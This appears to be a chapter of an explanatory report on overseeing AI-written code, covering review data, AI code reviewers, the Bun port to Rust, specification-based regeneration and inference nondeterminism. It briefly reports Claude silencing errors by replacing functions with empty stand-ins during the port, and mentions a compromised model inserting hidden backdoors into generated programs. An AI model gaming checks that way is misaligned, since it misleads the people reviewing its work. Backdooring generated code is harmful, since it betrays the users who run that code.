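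Passing tests provide only part of what a reviewer needs to check AI-written code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who has a short diff and a row of passed tests, but may not know whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk. In a large codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so evidence on these points exists only if somebody has arranged to record it.

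Human reviewers missed defects long before AI wrote code. In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird classified 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14% concerned defects, although developers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. A year later, Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects and found that components with little participation in review tended to have more defects after release. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the amount of review matters even though most comments aren't about defects.

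### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

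The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Pull requests also got longer.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
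| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, which the percentages don't show. People didn't stop reviewing, since they commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

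Two common indicators of quality, the merge rate and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts), fell only slightly. A disaster would probably have shown up in these figures, because developers would have undone many more merged changes if half of them had broken the product. But the figures are weak evidence about the quality of review, since a level merge rate could mean that the code is good or that reviewers have stopped objecting.

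The revert rate has a different problem, because it can stay flat while the number of faults grows. A team that merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 has a rate of 2%. If it merges 2,000 and reverts 40, the rate is the same, but its users encounter twice as many faults. At the company, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so the share of reverts fell while their number grew. Developers can also only revert faults they have noticed, and they often repair faults with a new pull request instead. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests in general, by a factor of 2.6, but it isn't possible to tell from the data whether they repaired old bugs or new AI-written ones. A check on what authors did in the week after an AI-authored change found no disproportionate rise in fixes, but it couldn't link a fix to the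 change that made it necessary.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse but that there may still be hidden problems. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. A company could measure review directly by planting known bugs in pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept pace mainly by putting a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review.

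### Review in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds that, in public code repositories from 224 organisations, human review tends to decline as evidence of AI automation increases. Pull requests with traceable AI use typically had a review rate 8 percentage points lower than others. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on how they wrote it.

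According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

An auditor can't tell whether somebody read these changes carefully without commenting or nobody read them at all. The same is true of the silent approvals at He's company, and it remains true where a tool's terms make the user responsible for checking its output.

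### Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code

Reviewers might compensate by being more careful with AI-written code, if they know which code that is. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair Java programs written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The researchers told half of them where the code came from. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the other 14 said they hadn't realised a model wrote it.

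The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. Informed participants also searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher mental workload.

This wasn't a strict test of recognition, because participants didn't have to tell human code from machine code, and many may never have wondered who wrote it. The difference in repairs is only just statistically significant and is based on 12 bugs. The errors also came from an older generation of models. In a program about zoo animals, Copilot gave a lion feathers, and in another it copied the expected answers from the examples into the code. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that produced such mistakes. Errors by current agents are probably harder to spot. Eleven participants praised the code's style and readability, so how tidy a program looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

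A label is most useful when it singles out a few changes for extra attention. At He's company, it would apply to nine out of ten pull requests, and reviewers whose load had already doubled would have to take the extra care.

### Tying code to recorded decisions

One of Tang's participants said he could ask a human programmer about their ideas but didn't know how Copilot arrived at its code. In *AuditCoder*, Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026) try to supply part of the missing explanation by recording decisions before any code exists.

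In their system, a model first divides the task into parts. Each part gets a permanent identifier and a "contract" that states its inputs, outputs and the conditions its result must meet. Further model calls write the code for each part. Every function or block of code belongs to exactly one part, and the system records the results of checks and any later repairs under that part's identifier.

One of their examples is a seven-day travel pass. A pass bought on day 1 should cover days 1 to 7, but the program drops day 1 too early. The code that tracks the covered days belongs to a part called S2. A check links the error to S2, and the system rewrites only the code that S2 owns, then runs all the checks again. It keeps the new version only if that version does strictly better than the old one. A reviewer can later look up S2 to see what the code is for, what went wrong and what the repair changed.

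With a DeepSeek model, AuditCoder solved 89% of 200 programming exercises, compared with 87% for CodeSim, the best of the systems without such records. Keeping the record didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Of the 52 programs that failed at first, the system found a part to repair in 44, and 30 of those repairs passed tests it hadn't been given.

Huang and colleagues also report that 97.25% of the records contained code, a contract, an origin for the inputs and check results, but this means only that the fields were not empty. A language model judges the individual parts without running the code. If the planning model gets the task wrong, the record will link every line to the wrong decision. A reader may notice such a mistake more easily in a sentence of the plan than in forty lines of code. People who want to oversee specifications instead of code hope for the same benefit.

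AuditCoder's repairs covered 22% of a program's parts on average, but the accepted ones changed about 56% of its lines. When Huang and colleagues planted faults in 100 programs, AuditCoder repaired 85, slightly fewer than two systems that keep no such record (86 and 87). The case for the method therefore depends on how useful its records are to human readers, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether they help reviewers find errors. They also tested the method mostly on short Python programs, whereas such records are most needed in codebases too large for anyone to know in full.

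### A million lines in eleven days

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner merged the Rust version after 11 days, in a pull request that added just over a million lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Reading a million lines at 500 an hour would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year.

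Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work. He read a lot of the code, but not all of it, and relied on several other checks.

**Tests.** Bun's tests are in TypeScript, which both versions of the program can run, so the same tests worked for the old and the new code. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite passed on six platforms, and he verified that the tests were really running.

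Sumner asked for an almost literal translation, not a better design, so that reviewers could compare each Rust file with its Zig original. Two more copies of Claude looked for errors in every change, without seeing the reasoning behind it and with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, Claude was getting rid of error messages by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

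Rust's compiler, the software that turns the code into a runnable program, also rejects certain memory errors that had caused many of Bun's crashes.

Sumner oversaw the port mostly by supervising how Claude wrote and checked the code. He could explain that process to a third party and support his explanation with tests and a history of more than 6,000 commits (recorded changes), but he could not have vouched for every line from his own reading.

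Nineteen known regressions, meaning things the port broke, got past all these checks. One involved a command called "assert" in Zig and "debug_assert!" in Rust. Zig always evaluates the expression inside the command, while Rust leaves it out of the released version of a program. Part of the page-refresh feature for web developers depended on that expression being evaluated, so it worked in testing builds and failed in released ones. The two lines look almost identical, so a person comparing them could easily miss the difference.

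Another regression should have been easier to find by reading the code. The old program reserved storage in blocks of 2,048 entries, while the new one used blocks of 64, and a comment beside the 64 marked it as a temporary stand-in. The smaller blocks reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The port seems to have gone well overall. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed Claude Code program. This independently confirms that the new version is in use, but not that it is sound. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model that did the port, so a detailed outside assessment would be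 useful.

A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the old program supplies the right answer for almost any input. If the bank asks an agent to build software for a new kind of loan, it has nothing to compare the result with, and the tests cover only what somebody thought of. Comparison also can't find mistakes that both versions share. Bun's Rust port copied an error from the Zig code that made the program try to write just past the end of a list. Rust blocked the write, and Bun crashed.

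### Can models review the code that models write?

In the Bun port, copies of the same model wrote and reviewed the code. The case for relying on such reviewers is strongest when we compare them with human review in practice, including at He's company, where many approvals came without a comment. A model can read every change in full, however many there are.

Yang and colleagues tested how well this works by giving AI reviewers the original pull requests from their collection, without telling them that there was a bug. A review counted as a success if one of its first five comments identified the bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which were discovered later.

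| Reviewing model | Found, of bugs caught by people | Found, of bugs missed by people | Average cost per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |

A team that can afford an AI reviewer has little reason not to use one. Claude Opus 5 could have flagged 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers missed in these projects before the code was merged, for about three dollars and a ten-minute wait per pull request. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, would have found 36%.

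The results give less support for using it in place of people. The open-source bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. On the company's private code, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. A smaller share of the bugs there was visible in the diff, but that explained only a fifth of the gap. The rest may be due to missing knowledge of the company's business, memorised public code or something else. Opus 5 also made about six comments per pull request, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them matched the known bug, so the number of false alarms among the others is unknown.

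The main objection to using several AI reviewers is that they may miss the same bugs. If two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs and their errors are independent, both will miss only about 8%, but if they miss exactly the same bugs, the figure stays at 28%.

One result in the study suggests that the models miss many of the same bugs. When Yang and colleagues compared Opus 5 with each of the other models, they found regressions of at most 1.2%. If this means that the bugs another model caught and Opus 5 missed make up at most 1.2% of the total, adding GPT-5.6 Sol as a second reviewer would raise the share of bugs found from 71.9% to 73.1% at best. If the models' errors were independent, the share would rise to about 88%. The models may have the same blind spots because their training was similar, or some bugs may be hard for any reader of the repository to find.

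The test doesn't cover a model checking its own kind of mistakes, which is the case that matters most for Bun. The pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of the code. Yang and colleagues did observe reviewing agents trusting misleading descriptions and comments that came with the code. When an agent writes both the code and its description, one misunderstanding can produce both a bug and a confident explanation of why the code is right. Withholding the author's reasoning from the reviewer, as Sumner did, is sensible, but it doesn't help if the reviewer misunderstands the task in the same way.

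People and models seem to miss different bugs, since Opus 5 missed a fifth of those that people had caught. People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and models at spotting severe bugs. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would find 82.1% of the bugs. This number depends heavily on how they built the collection. People get credit for half of the bugs by design, Opus 5 adds 64.2% of the other half, and the collection excludes bugs that nobody ever found.

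The calculation also assumes that people review code just as well when an AI reviews it too. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not rise, and they saved no time. A team that wants two different readers may therefore do better if people read a change before they see the model's comments.

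## Could people oversee a specification instead of source code?

When agents write more code than people can read, reviewers could instead read a specification, a shorter document that states what the software must do. Some researchers propose that people maintain only the specification and have a model generate the code again whenever it changes. The bank would then raise its threshold by editing a sentence in the specification and replacing the whole screening program with a new one. People would not edit the program itself and might not read it.

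### Generating the program again instead of editing it

In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) asks why developers should keep maintaining source code if they never look at it. He points to GeneXus, a development platform whose users described their data and business rules in a formal model. The platform generated COBOL or Java from the model, and users changed the model instead of the generated code. They could rely on the generator because it followed fixed rules.

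A language model has no fixed rules of translation, so Di Santi proposes a broader specification:

S = (R, C, I, T, O)

R stands for the requirements, C for conditions that must always hold, I for the format of inputs and outputs, T for the tests and O for operational goals such as speed. His protocol has four steps:

1. Freeze a numbered version of the specification.
2. Have a model write the program from it, without showing the model any earlier version of the program.
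3. Run the program against tests that are the same for every version, and keep the prompt, the program and the results.
4. When a requirement changes, edit the specification and start again, instead of patching the program.

Di Santi tested only part of this. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten programs that price orders and ten that decide whether a user may access something. Each pricing program was run on 1,013 test cases and each access program on 1,020, and all 20 programs passed every case. With only ten programs of each kind, the failure rate for either kind could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and Di Santi acknowledges that a larger trial is needed.

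The pricing specification also leaves very little open. It contains the full discount and tax tables and a rounding rule. The tax on a two-dollar order in California, at 7.25%, is 14.5 cents. The specification rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives 14 cents, while the rule most people learn at school gives 15. Without a rounding rule, two programs could charge different amounts and both meet the specification. The tests come from the same specification, so if it contained an outdated tax rate, all ten programs would charge the wrong tax and pass.

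The experiment never changed a requirement, and nobody had to find a mistake in the specification, so it doesn't show that overseeing a specification works. Neither program keeps data between requests, though most business software does. If the bank's new program stores ownership stakes in a different format from the old one, somebody has to convert the existing records. Di Santi calls the loss of earlier decisions, such as the choice of format, "regeneration amnesia" and leaves the problem open.

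### Rebuilding changes at Meta

Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tried regeneration on 72 real projects at Meta. In each project, a developer had used a coding agent to change the company's codebase. A model read the conversation and the resulting code and wrote a specification. A second agent, which had seen neither the conversation nor the resulting code, then had to make the change again from the specification and the codebase as it was before the change.

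They scored each attempt from 0 to 6:

score = 3t + 2c + a

Here t is the share of tests passed and c is the share of behavioural conditions met. A model had extracted these conditions from the session and the developer's summary. The last term, a, is 1 if another model judges that the new code fulfils the intent of the original, and 0 otherwise.

One project was a tool for deleting leftover records. The attempt based on the specification scored 6. An attempt based on the developer's summary for reviewers scored 0.5, because it passed neither of two tests, met 3 of 12 conditions and failed the overall judgement (3 × 0 + 2 × 0.25 + 0). The summary omitted, for example, the requirement that the tool count failures to read a record separately from failures to delete one.

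Of the 72 projects, 68 received a complete grade. The average score was 5.06, and 54% passed all three checks. Paltenghi and Chandra also tried shorter and more detailed specifications:

| Text given to the second agent | Average length in characters | Distinctive code terms copied from the original | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | 2,129 | Not reported | 4.23 |
| Short specification | 2,117 | 23.7% | 4.81 |
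| Standard specification | 6,960 | 38.6% | 5.06 |
| Detailed specification | 11,836 | 62.6% | 5.55 |

The short specifications did better than the developers' summaries of the same length, so content matters as well as length. But the highest-scoring specifications copied most of the distinctive terms in the code, and such specifications are the least useful as a replacement for reading the code.

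A score of 5.06 out of 6 is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests carry half the weight and in 58% of projects they also passed on the old code, before the change. An agent that did nothing would therefore earn about 1.7 points on average from the tests alone. The behavioural conditions were much stricter, and the old code didn't pass them in any project.

Paltenghi and Chandra then had a model rewrite the specifications that scored below 6, for up to three rounds, and kept the best result for each project. This raised the average to 5.74. The rewriting model saw the original code and the condition that failed. Scores varied by about half a point between runs with the same specification, so keeping the best of several attempts would raise the average even if the specifications hadn't improved.

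The second agent also had information beyond the specification. It could explore the rest of the codebase, and according to the instructions for writing specifications, the tests for the change are already in the working directory. If the agent could read those tests, some of the missing requirements may have come from them. It is therefore premature to claim that all the code can be discarded, since the existing code supplied conventions that nobody had written down.

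A bigger problem for oversight is that the specification is derived from what the first agent did and what the developer accepted. If the developer overlooked a bug, the model may write it into the specification as a requirement. A reviewer might notice it more easily there than in the code, but Paltenghi and Chandra leave to future work the question of how well people can review these documents.

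### A coding agent from 926 words

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code write a coding agent in Python from a 926-word specification that a language model had written. He then gave the new agent the same specification, and it wrote another version of itself. He concludes that the specification is the lasting product, that reviewers should examine it instead of the code, and that a team can regenerate the code at any time.

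He judged success by checking both programs by hand against the specification, and he reports no score, test suite or count of failed attempts. The agents are also only harnesses that send requests to an existing language model, whose weights the specification doesn't describe and the experiment didn't rebuild. The result shows that a current model can write a small harness from a short description, which is useful but much less surprising than an agent reproducing itself.

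Monperrus recommends keeping specifications under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. The specification of Attractor, a larger project he mentions, has about 34,900 words. At the same pace, a reviewer would need almost six hours to read it, and would have to notice contradictions between distant passages. Reviewing the specification of a large system may therefore involve some of the same problems as reviewing a large pull request.

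He also suggests looking for ambiguities by giving the specification to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave alike. If they don't, that is good evidence of a gap, but agreement is only weak evidence that there is none, because both may have made the same wrong guess. When Paltenghi and Chandra repeated their rebuilds, the agents often did this, and pairs of failed attempts were almost as similar to each other (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1) as pairs of successful ones (0.89). That experiment used only one model, and two different models might agree less often on a wrong answer.

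### Why a model is not a compiler

Programmers already trust compilers to produce machine instructions that hardly any of them inspect. If a specification replaces source code, the model that turns it into code might seem to be just another compiler.

A programming language defines what most statements mean, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. If it turns "stake >= 0.30" into a test for more than 0.30, anyone can prove from the language's definition that the compiler has a bug. A specification in English has no such definition behind it. If it includes the instruction "flag large owners", a model has to choose what counts as large, and nobody can prove the choice wrong. This difference is more important than the usual objection, which is that a compiler gives the same output every time while a model may not, and it would remain even if a model always wrote the same program.

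Compilers can also be compromised. In 1984, Ken Thompson described one that inserts a back door into the programs it translates, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. Monperrus points out that a compromised model could do the same to every program it generates. He recommends pinning the model's version and logging each generation. This helps investigators identify the programs a compromised model wrote, but reading the specification would never reveal the back door.

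### Recording the choices a specification leaves open

The choices a model makes for itself often go unnoticed. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 small programming tasks, each with one question deliberately left open and two reference programs that answer it differently. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished between the two answers, so passing every test would not show which answer a program used.

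Mitsui's remedy is a "decision pin", a record with three parts: the open question, an input on which the possible answers differ, and the result that a person has chosen. For example, the requirement for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius leaves open what to do with a negative radius. A model identifies this question and writes two throwaway programs, one that reports an error for a negative radius and one that calculates the volume anyway. Software then runs both on a proposed input. A radius of 3.5 doesn't distinguish them, because both return the same volume. With −2, one reports an error and the other returns −33.51. A person picks the result they want, and the record serves as both an instruction for later versions and a test of them.

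For the bank, an owner with a stake of exactly 30% would make a good pin, because that stake meets "at least 30%" but not "more than 30%". A 35% stake would not, because it meets both.

The method produced a usable pin for 34 of the 40 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and for 36 with GPT-5.5. Mitsui then used the pins to classify 703 independently written programs, and 96% to 97% of the results matched the benchmark's classification. Some of the errors show the limits of checking a single input. On one task, several programs crashed on the pinned input, and the check counted the crash as a deliberate error message.

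Models that received the pins as instructions followed them in all 210 attempts, but the instruction contained the answer being tested, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. On other inputs, the pins did no better than ordinary sentences that stated precisely which cases a rule covers, though the pins have the advantage that people can also run them.

This matters most when two rules interfere. One recorded decision was that a function should accept decimals, so that 3.5 gives 29.75. A separate rule required invalid input to cause an error. With a dozen rules in the prompt, both models treated 3.5 as invalid and rejected it. Mitsui asked each model five times which rules conflicted with the one about decimals, and neither ever named the rule responsible, but running the pin exposed the problem immediately.

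Pins would still require a lot of human attention. Only 37% to 40% of the questions for which the method produced an input concerned the choice that Mitsui had planted, and a person would have to deal with the others too. He didn't measure how long this takes. The tasks were also single functions, so the study provides little evidence about large systems, where hundreds of decisions accumulate.

### What a proof covers

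Formal specification goes further by stating requirements in mathematics, so that people can prove things about them. It has long been too expensive for most software. Farchi (2026) argues in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* that language models remove much of this cost because they can point out ambiguities, draft proofs and write the code.

Farchi's example is a bank transfer. If the source account holds at least the amount f, the transfer subtracts f from it and adds f to the target account. Otherwise nothing changes. The property to prove is that the total amount of money stays the same. It holds because a successful transfer changes the total by −f + f = 0, and a rejected transfer changes no balance. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the generated program grew from 106 to 265 lines, so a code reviewer would have had more than twice as much to read. The same proof still applied because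 a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later.

A proof covers only the property it states. Farchi had ChatGPT rewrite the specification in Z, a formal notation based on set theory and logic. The first version didn't require the source account to belong to the user named as its owner, so it would have allowed withdrawals from other people's accounts. The proof couldn't reveal this omission, because stealing money doesn't change the total. Farchi found it by reading the specification, which supports his view that people should review it.

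The published specification has another gap, which Farchi doesn't mention. It doesn't require the source and target to be different accounts, though the proof implicitly assumes they are. Suppose someone transfers 10 from an account holding 100 to the same account. A program that reads both balances first, then writes 90 and then 110, leaves the account with 10 too much. Farchi's simulations compared the totals before and after each transfer and never found a difference, so the generated programs probably avoided this mistake. If so, that was because of how the model wrote the code, since neither the specification nor the proof ruled the mistake out.

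Farchi acknowledges a more general limit. His proof covers the specification, but nothing proves that the generated code follows it. Tools such as Dafny can check code against a formal specification mechanically, but he didn't use one. His title therefore overstates what the method achieves. The method gives good reasons to trust the specification, but the code still needs testing.

### Writing machine code directly

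If nobody reads source code, a model could skip writing it. Elon Musk has claimed that AI will turn a description of what people want directly into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can run.

This would remove the source code that reviewers and investigators now inspect. Even when nobody reads an agent's source code before it goes into use, somebody can read it after a failure. In the port of Bun, the comment about the temporary block size would have helped anyone tracing that fault. A binary contains no comments and usually few of the names that programmers give to variables and functions.

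Models could explain binaries to us, as a defender of Musk's idea might argue, but somebody would have to check the explanations. Models may well become good at this, and conventional tools can already reconstruct rough source code from a binary. But Claude sometimes explained away what it found in the weights Kundu gave it, and it could do the same with binaries. A readable program would be better evidence, because people could run it alongside the binary and compare the two. But anyone who needs such a program could have asked the model for it in the first place and used an ordinary compiler to produce the binary.

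Skipping source code would therefore need a large benefit to be worthwhile, and there is little evidence of one. Di Santi's programs were in LLVM IR, a low-level language that compilers use internally. LLVM IR is still text, and he used conventional tools to turn it into binaries. In an earlier test, such a program ran about 74 times faster than one in Python. But Python is known for being slow, so a fairer comparison would be with a program that a model wrote in a fast language such as Rust. Di Santi didn't measure speed or memory use in the later experiment.

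### Compiling a description into weights

Some tasks, such as deciding whether a message is urgent, are hard to write as readable rules. Programmers often handle these tasks by sending each input to a hosted model. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a description of such a task into a small file that runs on the user's own computer.

The "compiler" consists of two models with 4 billion weights each. The first restates the task description clearly and adds a few examples. The second takes both the original and the restated description and produces a LoRA adapter in a single pass, without any training for the new task. A smaller, fixed model with 0.6 billion weights then performs the task, with the adapter attached and the restated description in its prompt. For example, given "Need your signature by EOD!", this model should answer "urgent". Each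 new task needs only another adapter of about 23 megabytes.

On tasks from their own collection, this system gave exactly the expected answer 73.78% of the time, compared with 68.70% for a model with 32 billion weights given the description as a prompt. It used about a fiftieth of the larger model's memory. The comparison favours the new system because Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on millions of examples from the same collection, although not on the test tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote both the tasks and the expected answers, and the test included only cases where a second OpenAI model agreed. The score therefore measures how well the small model imitates GPT-5.2 on fairly clear cases, and the small model still gets about one in four of these wrong.

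Whether an adapter improves oversight depends largely on what it replaces. It is an improvement over a hosted model because the deployer holds the file, can keep old versions and can test exactly what it will use, and no provider can change the program unnoticed. The messages also stay on the deployer's computer.

Reviewers can check much less of the program than they could with readable code. If an office changes "urgent means due today" to "urgent means due this week", the edit is clear in the description, but the compiler may produce about 38 million completely different, unreadable numbers. The restated description is readable, but it is only half of the program, and the adapter may push the model towards a different answer. As with a change to a prompt, the office would have to compare both versions on real messages before approving the edit.

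## Can the same output or program be produced again?

An office that keeps its adapter file can load the same weights next year, but the model may give a different answer to the same message. How much this matters depends on what the office wants to repeat. An auditor may want the same output, character for character, to check that a rejection letter came from the model the office names. A manager may accept the same behaviour within a tolerance, such as the same decision in at least 99% of past cases, regardless of wording. Someone who has a program that a model wrote last year may only want to run it again, which need not involve the model.

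| What people want to repeat | What has to stay the same | Where this is practical |
|---|---|---|
| A model's exact output | Prompt, weights, settings, serving software and hardware | Weights the deployer holds |
| A model's behaviour, within a tolerance | Prompt, model version and main settings | Weights the deployer holds, or a hosted model until the provider changes or retires it |
| The results of a finished program | The code, its input and the other software it uses | Generated code |

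An old prompt is easy to keep, but the prompt alone is never enough to reproduce what a model did. Regenerating a program from its specification can at best reproduce the program's behaviour, since the model may write different code each time.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The most obvious reason outputs differ is that software usually picks each token with a random draw. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, because the software then always picks the token with the highest score. Another option is to reuse the same seed, the number from which the software calculates its "random" choices, so that it makes the same choices again. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a seed that users can set for each request in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

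Customers of a hosted model may be unable to set either the temperature or the seed. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, but promised only that outputs would "mostly" be identical when the seed, the other settings and a code for the server's configuration all matched. Microsoft warned that answers could vary even then. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the seed setting is deprecated in one of OpenAI's interfaces and missing from another.

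Rounding is a less obvious cause. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example of what a computer calculates:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 0.1. But the usual number format keeps only about 16 digits, and 10²⁰ + 0.1 needs 22, so in the first line the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. The order of the additions therefore affects the result. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, usually with much less precision.

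Rounding alone wouldn't make outputs vary if the computer always added numbers in the same order, because it would make the same errors every time. Thinking Machines argues that the calculations that turn a prompt into scores normally don't depend on which of the processor's parallel cores finishes first. The cores can finish in an unpredictable order, and many engineers blame this for the variation, but Thinking Machines considers that explanation mostly wrong. Repeating one large matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor always gives identical results.

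The order of the additions changes because of other users' requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software chooses how to divide the additions according to the size of the batch. When there are many requests, each core can add up a whole list, but when there are few, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one list among several cores and combine their partial sums. This can change the last digits of a score, although the other users' text doesn't become part of the answer.

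Such a small change usually has no effect on the output. But when two tokens have almost the same score, it can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different text, and the answers can become very different.

Two runs are more likely to differ somewhere in a long answer than in a short one. If each token has a 0.1% chance of differing between the runs, independently of the others, the chance that all tokens match is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% for an answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% for one of 1,000. Real differences are less evenly spread, because most tokens are much more likely than any alternative and a few are nearly tied with one.

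Outputs can also change when the provider replaces the model behind a name or changes the software around it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Both models kept their names, and their weights may not have changed. In October, OpenAI changed a default in its Agents API, a service in which it runs the harness, so that the software now shortens long conversations in the background. An agent could therefore reach the same step with a different prompt, even if the customer had changed nothing.

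Tools can also return different results on a later run. If the bank's agent looks up an owner's stake in a public register, the stake may have changed since last month. The model may then correctly give a different answer, and nobody could tell from the two answers alone that the register was the reason.

### How much outputs vary at temperature zero

Thinking Machines asked an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", both of which are correct.

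LMSYS ran 50 trials of several tests with a much smaller Qwen model. In ordinary operation, the model produced between 1 and 18 different outputs, depending on the prompt and the software.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, looked at when answers to the same request diverge. They ran 350 requests through a Llama model with 8 billion weights, first one at a time and then on a busy server, with 512 tokens per answer. In the cases they plotted, the two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched to the end. After the first different token, most pairs soon had little in common.

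There is less evidence about code. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) cites a study of ChatGPT by Ouyang and colleagues, who found that temperature zero reduced the differences between programs written for the same task but did not remove them. The models they tested are now old. Comparing what programs do is also more useful than comparing how they are written. Two programs can use different names and a different structure and still give the same results, as Di Santi's pricing programs did on every test. But changing a single token, such as ">=" to ">", can also change the results.

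### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines' remedy is to add the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests the server is processing. It calls this batch-invariant computation. Suppose the model must combine 1,000 stored values from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide them into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and keep them in a single group when it is busy. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, so it makes three full groups and one of 232. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

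Batch-invariant software is slower because it can no longer divide the work in whatever way is fastest. In Thinking Machines' test with a small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS built the method into SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In all of LMSYS's tests, this mode produced the same output each time a prompt was repeated.

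One request that needs repeatable output can slow down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method that makes output repeatable, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

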